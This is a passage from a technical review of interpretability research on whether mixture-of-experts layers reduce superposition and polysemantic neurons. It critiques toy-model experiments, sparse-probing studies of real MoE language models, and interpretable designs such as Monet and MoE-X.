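Expert layers use up only part of the features' sparsity because the router skips whole experts rather than single neurons, and the network computes everything inside the experts it selects. Suppose the router uses each expert on a quarter of the inputs and sends every input that contains feature A to the same one. If A is present in 1% of all inputs, it is present in 4% of that expert's inputs. A is still absent from the other 96%, and the toy networks of 2022 already used superposition when features were absent 80% of the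 time. If k of E equally used experts are active on each input, routing can make a feature at most E/k times as common among an expert's inputs. By this argument, superposition should fall as routing becomes sparser, and disappear only in an extreme case.

Elhage and colleagues called the network that uses computation only for active neurons a bound that is "likely too optimistic". They offered expert layers as a reason to think competitive models without superposition might be possible, but did not recommend building them that way.

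The same theory can also support the opposite prediction. Features that rarely occur together interfere least when superposed, and the 2022 networks tended to store such features in opposite directions along one dimension, while features that occurred together got separate dimensions if there was room. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) infer from this in *RouterInterp* that a router benefits from grouping unrelated features in one expert, where they can share neurons with little interference. Such an expert would have a lot of superposition.

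Jermyn and colleagues tried removing connections at random, and they fixed which connections remained before training. The router in an expert layer selects which weights to use for each input, so one can't infer much about expert layers from that test.

### How to count features in a layer

To test the prediction, one needs a number for how much superposition a network has. Elhage and colleagues supplied two. The first, feature dimensionality, is the fraction of a dimension that one feature has to itself:

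Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The top of the fraction is about 1 if the network represents the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The bottom adds up how far every stored feature, including i itself, extends along that direction.

Two features of length 1 stored at right angles have an inner product of 0, so each has dimensionality 1/(1 + 0) = 1. If the two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, their inner product is −1, its square is 1, and each has dimensionality 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Three features of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart in a plane each have dimensionality 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = ⅔, and these add up to the two dimensions available.

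The second number, features per dimension, describes the whole layer. It is the sum of ‖Wᵢ‖² over all features, which roughly counts the features represented, divided by the number of dimensions m. (The 2022 paper plots the reciprocal, dimensions per feature.) The pair at right angles scores 2/2 = 1, and the pair sharing one dimension scores 2/1 = 2. With unit-length directions, a score above 1 means that there must be superposition, but a score of 1 or less doesn't rule it out, because unused dimensions still count toward m. If two features share one dimension and a second dimension is unused, the score is 2/2 = 1, the same as for two features at right angles, although each feature has only half a dimension to itself.

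In dense toy networks, superposition sets in abruptly. Consider a network with one dimension and two equally important features, each present with probability p and, when present, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network can store one feature and always guess the average for the other, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. It can also store both in opposite directions without any bias terms, which causes errors only when both are present and gives an expected squared error of p²/3. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7. As p rises past that value, storing one feature becomes better than storing both, so the best weights jump from (1, −1) to (1, 0). Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They found it both in calculations of this kind and in trained networks, as they varied the sparsity of the features and the importance of the second one.

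### The 2025 test

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson kept the synthetic data and replaced the single network with several experts. Each expert is a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Expert e multiplies the n features by a weight matrix Wᵉ to get m numbers, then uses the same weights in reverse:

x′ = ReLU((Wᵉ)ᵀWᵉx + bᵉ).

The router is another weight matrix. It scores every expert, a softmax turns the scores into shares, and only the k experts with the highest shares run. The loss is the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, weighted by feature importance. The researchers left out the load-balancing penalty that developers of large models commonly add to keep the router from using only a few experts.

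Their comparison of networks with equal total size used 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, divided up in four ways:

| Network | Active experts | Dimensions per expert | Active share of experts | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 1 | 5 | 25% | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 20% | 4 |
| 20 experts | 5 | 1 | 25% | 5 |

Excluding the router, these networks have the same total number of parameters, but the dense one uses four or five times as many of them on each input. In other experiments, the researchers kept one expert active and added more experts of the same size, so the total number of parameters grew while the number active on each input stayed the same.

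The expert networks had fewer features per dimension than the dense network, and fewer still as the number of experts rose. The expert networks also lacked the dense network's abrupt changes. As feature sparsity and importance varied, they moved gradually between ignoring a feature, superposing it and giving it its own dimension.

The dense network had a lower reconstruction loss at every level of feature sparsity, by roughly 0.03–0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts rose. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson describe the losses as comparable and suggest that sparse routing may make models more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". Their figures don't support that for networks of equal total size. But a network that uses a quarter of its dimensions at a time should do worse in this comparison, and the 2022 argument was about networks with equal computation. Testing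 that argument would mean comparing the four-expert network with a dense network that has five dimensions.

The higher loss also makes the lower superposition harder to interpret. A network can reduce its features per dimension by storing features more cleanly or by leaving some out, and leaving features out raises the loss. Comparing networks with the same loss would help distinguish between these two causes.

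Training difficulties weaken the evidence that the expert networks have no phase change. In dense networks, the phase change is a property of the best possible weights. The expert networks were harder to train, and their losses varied from one setting to the next even though the researchers trained ten networks for each setting and kept the best. If the networks they kept missed the best solution by different amounts, a sharp boundary could look gradual.

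### What the experts learned

A very small network with two features and three experts of one dimension each shows how routing can remove the need for superposition. The researchers trained it from three different starting points, and only the third run reached the best solution, although it was available to all three. In the first run, the router sent every input to one expert, and the loss was 0.08. In the second, it sent the small portion of inputs with feature 1 active to another expert, and the loss was 0.04. In the third, it used one expert when only feature 1 was present, another when only feature 2 was present, and the remaining expert when both were, and the loss was 0.025.

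The paper generalizes this into a proof that an expert network without superposition can exist. If no input contains more than m features, one can build a separate expert for every possible set of m features and send each input to an expert that covers it. No expert then has to store more features than it has dimensions. But this requires many experts, about 75 million for 100 features and experts with five dimensions.

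Trained networks fell well short of this ideal. The researchers trained 100 networks with ten experts each, where every expert had ten dimensions and there were 100 features to store. They then counted how many features each expert represented "monosemantically", by which they meant with little overlap:

| Features stored with little overlap | Experts, random starting router | Experts, router started with assigned features |
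|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 335 |
| One | 387 | 382 |
| Two | 138 | 227 |
| Three or more | 14 | 56 |

With a random start, the average expert had about 0.7 such features for its ten dimensions, and nearly half of the experts had none. When the researchers set the router's initial weights so that each expert began with its own group of features, the average rose to about 1.0. In a separate experiment where every feature was equally important, the experts put all the features in superposition.

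The paper also reports how often the router chose an expert when the feature that expert stored cleanly was present. For randomly started experts with one such feature, the router chose the expert on 9.6% of all inputs and 17.9% of inputs that contained the feature. The feature was therefore about 1.9 times as common among the expert's inputs as in the data as a whole. Perfect routing with ten experts and one active would have made it ten times as common. The assigned start raised the figure only to 2.4, partly because an input usually contains several features, which compete for the single active expert. When the stored feature was the only one present, the router chose its expert 67% of the time after a random start and 100% of the time after an assigned one.

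Sorting may be even weaker in language models, because the toy router reads the 100 features directly, before any compression. A language model's router reads a hidden state in which features may already be superposed, so it can confuse them before any expert has run.

### Whether sparser routing caused the drop

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson conclude that the ratio of active to total experts determines how much superposition there is. The comparison between networks with 4, 10 and 20 experts can't show this, because the ratio hardly changes (25%, 20% and 25%). If only this ratio mattered, the networks with 4 and 20 experts should have scored about the same.

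Instead, the experts got narrower and the number of ways to combine them grew. A network that picks one expert out of four and one that picks five out of 20 both use a quarter of their experts, but the first has four possible combinations and the second has 15,504. The second network's router can therefore match the active dimensions much more closely to each input. This might well reduce superposition, but the reduction would come from having many small experts rather than from leaving most of them idle.

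Narrow experts also have less room for superposition. A one-dimensional expert has only two directions, so it can store two features with tolerable interference, but a third would have to share a direction with one of the others, making the two indistinguishable. Elhage and colleagues found five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, or 2.5 per dimension, and in larger networks they found groups of eight features in three dimensions, or about 2.7 per dimension. A fall in features per dimension as experts shrink from five dimensions to one could therefore come partly from geometry rather than routing. Training dense networks with one, two and five dimensions on the same data would show how much.

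The way the score is averaged could produce the same trend. For a network of experts, the paper adds up the features stored in each one, weights them by the expert's usage pᵉ, and divides by the number of active dimensions:

features per dimension = (1/km) Σₑ pᵉ‖Wᵉ‖².

Here ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in expert e, a rough count of its features. The score depends on how the usage weights pᵉ are defined. They sum to k if pᵉ is the probability that expert e is active on a given input, and to 1 if pᵉ is the expert's share of all routing decisions. Suppose every expert stores exactly one feature per dimension, so that ‖Wᵉ‖² = m. The score should then be 1, which is the result when the usage weights sum to k (km/km = 1). If they sum to 1, the score is m/km = 1/k, which is too low whenever more than one expert is active.

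In the networks with 4, 10 and 20 experts, k is 1, 2 and 5. If the weights sum to 1, the scores are divided by 1, 2 and 5, so they would decline steadily even if the three networks stored their features in the same way. The decline is evidence of less superposition only if the weights sum to k. The usage figures come from ten-expert networks with one active expert, so their average of about 10% fits both conventions. The problem does not affect comparisons between a dense network and one with a single active expert.

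The experiments that add experts while keeping one active make routing sparser, but they also add parameters, and the average loss fell as they did so. No single experiment could change sparsity alone. If all experts are the same size, the active share of experts equals the active parameters divided by the total parameters (leaving out the router), so changing the share means changing at least one of those two counts. The best test is to vary the share twice, once with the total parameters held constant and once with the active parameters held constant, and see whether superposition falls both times.

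### "Monosemantic" without neurons

The paper's abstract reports that networks with sparser routing show greater "monosemanticity". The paper uses the word for features whose directions overlap little, and these experiments provide no evidence about whether neurons are monosemantic.

Each expert is an autoencoder whose m middle values don't pass through an activation function. These values therefore have no privileged basis, and rotating their axes changes neither feature dimensionality nor features per dimension. An expert could score a perfect 1 on both measures even if each of its m coordinates responded to a mixture of features. The experiments do test the 2022 prediction that routing reduces superposition, but readers who take "monosemantic" in its usual sense will think they tested whether each coordinate responds to a single feature, which would be more useful to know.

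### The part of the prediction that survives

As predicted, splitting a toy network into experts gave it less superposition than a dense network. The best evidence comes from the networks with one active expert, because the averaging problem doesn't affect them. The reason given in 2022, that sparser routing leaves less of the gap to exploit, is plausible but hasn't been tested on its own. There is less support for the hope that expert layers could make a competitive network without superposition, since much of the superposition remained and the expert networks had higher loss than dense networks of equal total size.

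Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) later made the comparison in small language models, in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained a five-layer expert model and a dense one with the same number of active parameters, then fitted a single sparse autoencoder to both. They found 910 features specific to the expert model and 3,226 specific to the dense model. The expert model may have had fewer because it had less superposition, or because it had learned fewer things. The features also came from the output of a whole layer rather than from inside the experts.

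*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) cites the toy result for more than it can support. It describes the result as showing that superposition decreases as routing becomes sparser, and builds on that claim to test full-size language models, where nobody knows the true features and researchers have to measure neurons instead.

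## Are neurons in expert layers more monosemantic in real language models?

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst and colleagues compared six language models that have expert layers to six dense models. They concluded that neurons in expert layers are consistently less polysemantic, and that the difference grows as routing becomes sparser. Their study tested a prediction, published in 2022, that expert layers reduce superposition. Nobody had specified how to measure this, so they chose their own measure.

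### Finding a concept with one neuron

Since nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers pick concepts that people can name and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect them in the activations. A probe that reads a whole layer can show that the layer contains the information, but not whether a single neuron carries it. *k*-sparse probing limits the probe to *k* neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed several versions of the method and applied them to more than 100 features in seven dense models.

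Herbst and colleagues used a version with four steps:

1. Collect tokens where the concept is present (inside a LaTeX subscript, say) and tokens where it is absent, and record every neuron's activation on each.
2. For each neuron, compute its average activation on the two groups and take the absolute difference.
3. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences and fit a logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.
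4. Test the classifier on tokens held back from the fitting, and compute its F1 score.

F1 combines precision P, the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of positive tokens that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a probe that uses one neuron does almost as well as a probe that uses 64, a single neuron carries most of the layer's information about the concept. If it does much worse, the concept is probably spread over several neurons.

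A low score at k = 1 is still ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues explain that low precision with high recall can mean that the neuron is polysemantic, or that it represents something broader than the concept. High precision with low recall suggests that it represents something narrower, such as French nouns when the concept was French text. Herbst and colleagues report only F1 for their probes, and F1 alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

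A high score doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic either. Suppose a neuron fires on every LaTeX subscript and also on an unrelated feature found in 1% of other tokens. In a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative tokens, its precision would be 0.99 and its F1 above 0.99. In ordinary text where subscripts make up 1% of tokens, about half of its firings would be on the unrelated feature, and its F1 would be 0.67. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single concept, but warned that conclusive statements about monosemanticity "remain methodologically out of reach".

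### Six pairs of models

Herbst and colleagues tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX elements, 20 code elements such as loops and comments, and 10 surface properties of text such as capital letters and digits. They collected 5,000 tokens for each concept, half positive and half negative, and used three quarters for fitting and the rest for testing. For each expert, they kept only the tokens that the router had sent to it. They fitted probes with 1 to 64 neurons on every layer of the dense models and every expert in the mixture-of-experts models. Each model's score for a concept was that of its best layer or expert.

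Each expert model was compared with a dense model that has a similar number of active parameters, from the same family where possible. The expert model scored higher in all six pairs, and the gap was largest at k = 1. Expert models also scored higher in all four groups of concepts, and their scores varied less between concepts. The paper plots four of the pairs together, and their average scores lie between roughly 0.8 and 1.0. The gap at k = 1 in these pairs is therefore at most about 0.2, and even the dense models usually have a neuron that identifies the concept fairly well.

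To check whether the expert models benefit just from having more total parameters, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, with the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. OLMoE scored higher, which they took as strong evidence that sparse routing, rather than capacity, is the main cause. But models with equal numbers of parameters can have very different numbers of neurons. According to the layer sizes in the paper's appendix, OLMoE has about 1,050,000 neurons in its experts, while OLMo-7B has about 350,000 in its MLP layers. Since superposition is more useful when neurons are scarce, this threefold difference could affect the scores regardless of routing.

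The clearest comparison for the effect of routing sparsity is between Mixtral-8x7B, which activates a quarter of its experts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%. Mixtral scored noticeably lower, but the difference can't be much above 0.1 because all the expert models averaged roughly 0.9 or more. In a summary for general readers, Herbst and colleagues suggest that the industry's move toward sparser routing "is making AI more transparent by design".

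The choice of concepts limits that conclusion. Nouns, digits and code comments are common and useful to a language model, so it should represent them without superposition in any architecture, as the toy networks of 2022 did with their most important features. Gurnee and colleagues also probed for particular compound words and facts about people, which are rarer, but Herbst and colleagues left both groups out. Choosing the best layer also makes superposition harder to find. Gurnee and colleagues found signs that superposition is much more common in the first quarter of a dense model's MLP layers than in the rest, and a search for the best layer can skip those early layers.

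### Tokens the router has already sorted

Limiting each expert's probe to the tokens the router sent there affects the score in three ways, and the easiest to overlook is the change in the balance between positive and negative tokens. Suppose the router sends an expert 36% of the tokens with a concept and 4% of those without it. From a balanced set of 5,000 tokens, the expert receives 900 positive ones and 100 negative ones. A probe that always predicts "present" then has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95. On the original balanced set, the same probe would score 0.67. The paper doesn't mention rebalancing the tokens after the filter. Without rebalancing, picking the expert with the highest F1 favors experts that receive hardly any negative tokens, regardless of what their neurons do.

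The filter also leaves out missed cases. Suppose this expert has a perfect neuron, which fires on all 900 positive tokens and on nothing else. Its F1 within the expert is 1. But the router sent the other 1,600 positive tokens elsewhere, and if they count as misses, recall is 0.36 and F1 is 0.53. The neuron is only part of the model's representation of the concept. An appendix reports how many experts in each layer score within 95% of the best one for a concept, and in some cases there are dozens. Disabling one neuron to remove a concept would therefore often leave other experts still representing it.

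The third effect, which is easier to defend, is that the filter removes tokens that might have made the neuron fire for an unrelated reason. If a neuron would respond to both subscripts and Spanish verbs, but the router never sends Spanish to its expert, the model never computes the neuron on Spanish tokens. The response to Spanish verbs therefore affects neither the probe's results nor the rest of the network. The 2022 argument was that expert layers would help in this way, so removing such tokens is fair if the question is how the neuron behaves in use.

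Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as "an initial coarse filter" and say they wanted to measure the representation within the expert. That is a reasonable aim, but the comparison then needs a similar filter for the dense model. One could cluster the dense model's hidden states into 64 groups, treat each group like one expert's tokens, and probe the dense neurons on each group separately. If the dense model's scores rose to the level of the expert model's, the gap would be explained by the sorting of tokens rather than by the expert neurons themselves. The appendices contain no such test.

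### A thousand experts against a few dozen layers

OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, or 1,024 in all. Its score for a concept is the best of 1,024 results, while OLMo-7B's is the best of 32. The best of a larger set of results tends to be higher, even when the individual results are no better on average. For example, the largest of 32 random draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.1 on average, while the largest of 1,024 is about 3.2.

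The filter makes this worse because it leaves less data for each expert. OLMoE's router picks 8 experts out of 64, so the average expert receives about 625 of the 5,000 tokens, and its test set has about 156, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. If every expert and every dense layer had a true accuracy of 90%, the best of 1,024 experts would score about 97% by luck alone, and the best of 32 dense layers about 92%. Real experts differ in quality and their results aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the problem. The usual remedy is to pick the best expert or layer on one set of tokens and score it on another, but the paper describes only a training set and a test set.

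At k = 1 the dense models are at a further disadvantage. The method probes only one neuron from each component, the one with the largest difference in average activation, so it tests 32 of OLMo-7B's 350,000 neurons and 1,024 of OLMoE's. The selected neuron isn't always the best classifier, because a neuron with large, erratic activations can have a larger difference in averages than a more reliable neuron with smaller activations. The method may therefore never test the dense model's best neuron for a concept.

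The number of candidates also threatens the finding about routing sparsity. The models with the sparsest routing are the ones with the most experts to choose from:

| Model | Experts active per token | Active share | Experts in the whole model, at most | Neurons per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25% | 256 | 14,336 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 768 | 2,880 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1,024 |
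| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 of 66 | 9% | 1,848 | 1,536 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 65 | 6% | 3,055 | 1,536 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6% | 6,144 | 768 |

From top to bottom, the number of experts increases with each model, while the active share falls or stays the same. In the random-draw example, going from 256 draws to 6,144 raises the expected maximum from 2.8 to 3.7. A trend across these six models therefore can't show whether sparser routing made the neurons cleaner or the search just had more chances to find clean ones.

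Herbst and colleagues say they chose the best layer so that the results would reflect each architecture's upper bound. This protects against an unlucky choice of layer, but it doesn't make the two searches equal. Their count of near-best experts partly answers the worry about luck, because the best expert's score is unlikely to be a fluke when dozens of others score almost as well. But those experts were also probed on filtered tokens, so they share any bias from the filter. The fact that the gap is largest at k = 1 doesn't rule out an unfair advantage either. Such an advantage could apply at every k and still be most visible at k = 1, because with 64 neurons both kinds of model score close to 1 and have little room to differ.

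A fairer search could split each dense layer at random into 64 blocks of neurons, probe every block, and take the best, without training anything. One could also compare the typical expert with the typical dense block, which is closer to how most readers will understand the claim that expert neurons are less polysemantic.

### Labels for whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly monosemantic and the router sends it related tokens, the whole expert might have a function that a person can describe. Herbst and colleagues tested this on all the experts in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they found the passages in which it added the largest vector to the model's hidden state. They gave a language model 20 of these passages, along with the tokens that the expert made more likely, and asked it to describe the expert in at most 12 words. They then gave a second run of the same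 language model 10 new passages from the expert and 10 from other experts in the same layer, and asked it to identify the ones that fit the description.

Most experts scored an F1 above 0.8. One OLMoE expert, labelled "Closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers", scored 1.0. Another seems to complete the jargon of role-playing games. Some labels were too narrow. One expert promotes verbs after words like "can" and "to", but its label mentioned only verbs of achievement and overcoming, so the judge accepted a tenth of the genuine passages and the F1 was 0.18.

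Herbst and colleagues report better labels for models with sparser routing, but they compared only three models. They describe ERNIE as one of the denser ones, but it activates a smaller share of its experts than OLMoE does, or about the same share if you count the two shared experts that run on every token.

Lasy and colleagues later ran this labeling method under stricter conditions, with 15 positive and 85 negative examples per expert and a judge that required the context to match as well as the highlighted words. It scored 0.305 on OLMoE and 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b. On OLMoE, a plain list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens did better, at 0.342. Much of the drop from 0.8 comes from the new balance of examples. A judge that accepts 80% of positive examples and 20% of negative ones gets an F1 of 0.80 when the two are equally common, but 0.55 when only 15% are positive. Always answering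 "yes" scores 0.67 in the first case, which makes the earlier 0.8 less impressive, and 0.26 in the second. The two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable, as Lasy and colleagues say.

To test whether the labels predict what experts do, Herbst and colleagues wrote 20 new sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts, based on the expert's label. Each sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They ranked the layer's experts by how much each expert's output directly raised the target word's score. The labeled expert usually ranked among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not activate the labeled expert 80% of the time.

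Ranking in the top eight is a weak test, because OLMoE's router picks only eight experts per token. Once selected, an expert needs to do little more than push the prediction in the right direction. If the router used all experts equally, each would be idle on 87.5% of tokens, so 80% on the control sentences is about what one would expect from an expert unrelated to them. The contrast between the two kinds of sentence does show that labels help predict where the router sends tokens. Herbst and colleagues call this evidence causal, but they estimated each expert's direct contribution and didn't disable any experts to see whether the prediction changed.

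### One job or many

An accurate label for an expert can still leave out most of what the expert does. Lasy and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b and found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They then sorted the descriptions of these features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for features assigned at random. The experts were therefore somewhat coherent, but far from having one subject each. For example, one expert was active on both C preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

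Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, reached a more favorable view of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of an expert layer. Because that output is a weighted sum of the active experts' outputs, they could divide each autoencoder direction's activation exactly among those experts. In three layers, between 57% and 62% of directions had one dominant expert, defined as one supplying at least a fifth of the activation on average. Their descriptions of the directions each expert dominated showed a few main themes for most experts. For example, one expert handled Java and another handled front-end web code.

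The two studies used different models, and Lasy and colleagues looked at what attracts tokens to an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues looked at what the expert contributes. But the studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. An expert with a main theme can also do many other things that a display of its most frequent themes won't show. In the middle layer that Zhuo and colleagues studied, their figures imply that the average expert, which has 768 neurons, dominates about 9,000 directions. An autoencoder with a million directions probably splits some features across several directions, so 9,000 is not a count of features, but the number gives no reason to think that an expert has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

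Herbst and colleagues also tried to measure how narrowly the experts specialize. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters, from 10 broad ones to 5,000 narrow ones, and scored how much the mix of tokens each expert promotes differs from the layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In late layers, scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The score for the expert that closes LaTeX brackets rose from 0.05 to 0.35. They concluded that experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad domains. Zhuo and colleagues object that the cluster sizes were set by hand, so the score shows which of the chosen sizes fits best, not how finely the model divides the work. Part of the rise also follows from the method, because merging clusters can hide a difference between two distributions but can't create one. The low scores with 10 clusters are better evidence against broad domain experts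 than the rise is.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) goes further and describes experts, not neurons, as "architecturally monosemantic". Its evidence is how tokens are routed and the results of steering the model through its experts.

### Separating routing from the rest of the recipe

The paired models differ in more than their expert layers. Mixtral is paired with Pythia-12B, which has GELU neurons where Mixtral has gated ones, and Abedsoltan and colleagues found that the type of neuron alone can change monosemanticity scores. GLM and ERNIE are both paired with a Llama model from another developer. The OLMo and Qwen pairs are more closely matched, but their models still come from separate training runs, and Herbst and colleagues did not match training data or settings. The learning rate can also matter, as it did in the toy networks of Jermyn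 and colleagues. The gap has the same direction in all six pairs, which makes it less likely that differences in recipe explain all of it. But this agreement doesn't address the bias from the filter and the unequal search, which favor the expert model in every pair.

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, come closest to a comparison with a single recipe. They trained a dense model and a standard expert model with 19 layers each on the same 10 billion tokens of science and code, with nearly equal computation per token. The expert model activates 38 of 768 experts, or 5%, which is sparser than any model in the table above. To score a coordinate of a layer's output, a language model described it from the passages where it was most active, then judged how well the description fitted new passages. The researchers corrected for vague descriptions by checking how well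 a description borrowed from another coordinate fitted the same passages:

| Model | Own description | Borrowed description | Corrected score | Corrected score after random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard expert model | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |

After the correction, the dense model scores as more interpretable than the expert model, reversing the uncorrected result. In both models, the coordinates are no easier to describe than random directions. This doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, because they probed the neurons inside each expert, while these scores measure the layer's output, which has no privileged basis. The scores also come from one trained model of each kind. Mankash and colleagues have released both models, so anyone can now compare the inner neurons of the two architectures without a difference in training data.

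Herbst and colleagues have shown that, for common concepts, one can usually find an expert in which a single neuron separates the concept from the other tokens the router sends there. This is useful to someone looking for a place to start. It doesn't establish that the typical neuron in an expert layer is more monosemantic than the typical dense neuron, or that sparser routing is the reason.

Varying routing sparsity within one training recipe could test the second claim. Researchers could train several copies of a model with 16 layers of 64 experts on the same data, from several random starting points, and change only the number of experts active per token, from 2 to 64. Every copy would have the same number of neurons and the same 1,024 experts to search. The filter would still be stricter in the sparser copies, so the probes would need to use the same tokens for every copy, with a neuron's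 activation set to zero wherever the router does not select its expert. As with the toy models, a second series would need to keep the active parameters constant and add experts, with an equal number of candidates drawn at random from each model. If one-neuron scores rose as routing became sparser in both series, the 2022 argument would have its first direct support from language models. If the scores stayed flat, the trend from Mixtral to Qwen would most likely come from the filter, the search or the training recipes.

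## Expert layers built to be interpretable: Monet, MoE-X and single-neuron experts

Developers use ordinary mixture-of-experts layers to add parameters without adding much computation, and any gain in interpretability is a side effect. Other researchers have designed expert layers to be interpretable. Most of them reasoned that an ordinary expert, with hundreds or thousands of neurons, is too large to do only one thing, so they made experts much smaller or had fewer neurons active in each. They mostly tested their predictions in the same papers that made them, using measures they chose themselves.

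### Monet

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, set out to give every layer so many experts that each could be monosemantic. Hundreds of thousands of separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet builds them from shared parts. Each layer has 512 bottom halves, which turn the input into a few hidden activations, and 512 top halves, which turn those activations into an output. Any bottom half can join any top half, which makes 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Leaving out constant terms, the expert made from bottom half i and top half j computes

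Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x),

where Uᵢ and Vⱼ are the weights of the two halves and σ is the activation function. One router scores the bottom halves and another scores the top halves. The product of the two scores is the expert's weight in the output. A second version of Monet splits experts into left and right halves instead.

Experts that share a half are not independent. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, all 262,144 experts in a layer share 8,192 neurons. If the routers pick bottom halves 1 and 2 and top halves 3 and 4, they activate all four combinations, including any that don't suit the input. Monet has several pairs of routers in each layer, which reduces this problem.

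If the experts are monosemantic, deleting those for one subject should leave the others intact. To test this, Park and colleagues sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into 14 domains. They assigned an expert to a domain if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other domain. They then deleted each domain's experts in turn and retested the model on all 14 domains. For comparison, they removed neurons from a dense model of similar size, experts from OLMoE, and sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2. The averages over the 14 domains, in percentage points of accuracy, are:

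| Model | Removed for each domain | Fall in that domain | Fall in the other domains | Domains hurt most by their own removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 2.2% of experts | 2.7 | 0.2 | 13 of 14 |
| Dense model | 6% of neurons | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3 of 14 |
| OLMoE | Most activated expert | 4.9 | 2.2 | 6 of 14 |
| Gemma 2 with autoencoders | Domain's features | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2 of 14 |

The last column counts the domains that lost more accuracy when their own components were removed than when any other domain's were. Chance would give about one. Monet's 13 is good evidence that its routing separates subjects, and it partly makes up for the lack of a control that deletes the same number of randomly chosen experts.

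The comparison with the other models is less convincing. The dense model lost almost three times as large a share of its components, so we would expect more damage to other domains. For Gemma, nearly all the loss came from inserting the autoencoders, which lowered the score by 3.9 points before any features were suppressed. Subtracting that leaves a fall of 0.3 points in the target domain and less than 0.1 elsewhere. Suppressing the features therefore had almost no effect in any domain, which is a different failure from damaging the wrong ones.

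Some of the scores were also close to chance before any deletion. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and Monet scored 25.3% on mathematics. Its fall to 22.2% after deletion can't reflect lost knowledge of mathematics. Engineering has only 145 questions, so the 4.1-point fall there is a difference of six questions.

A test on programming languages gave larger effects. Deleting the Python experts from a version of Monet trained on code cut its success rate on Python problems from 31.6% to 1.1%, where success means solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts. Success rates on the other five languages fell by 1.1 points on average. Given the start of a Python function, the altered model sometimes continued in another language, such as shell script. Deleting the JavaScript experts was less effective, cutting the success rate on JavaScript problems from 30.4% to 21.3%.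 Park and colleagues didn't run this test on any other architecture, so we don't know whether an ordinary model's code neurons would separate by language as cleanly.

Experts can also separate subjects without being monosemantic. Around 40,000 experts count as biology experts, and a group that large can be specific to biology even if its members are not. One of them responds to "tort" in "tortoise", "tortilla" and "tortured". The paper labels another expert "Bay Areas" and contrasts it with one for "Bayesian", but seven of the "Bay Areas" expert's ten strongest tokens are "Water", mostly in the names of water authorities. The paper doesn't report how many experts have accurate labels and describes this as an open question.

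The better of Monet's two versions averaged 0.478 on standard benchmarks, close to the dense model's 0.484. But besides its experts, Monet also differs from the dense model in using a different activation function, reusing its routing decisions across four layers, and adding a training penalty that pushes each token toward a single expert. This penalty could produce specialization by itself. The researchers varied the penalty's strength and the sharing of routing decisions, but they measured the effect on benchmark scores and routing, not on the deletion tests.

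### MoE-X

Jermyn and colleagues, among others, had suggested from toy networks that layers with many neurons, few of them active at once, would have less superposition. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) started from this prediction. A mixture-of-experts layer fits the description because all its experts together can be treated as a single wide layer in which the router sets most experts' neurons to zero.

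Ordinary experts work against this because nearly every neuron inside an active expert is active, and the router does not favor experts with fewer active neurons. MoE-X therefore uses ReLU to make more neurons inside the experts inactive, and it routes each token to the experts it predicts will have the fewest active neurons.

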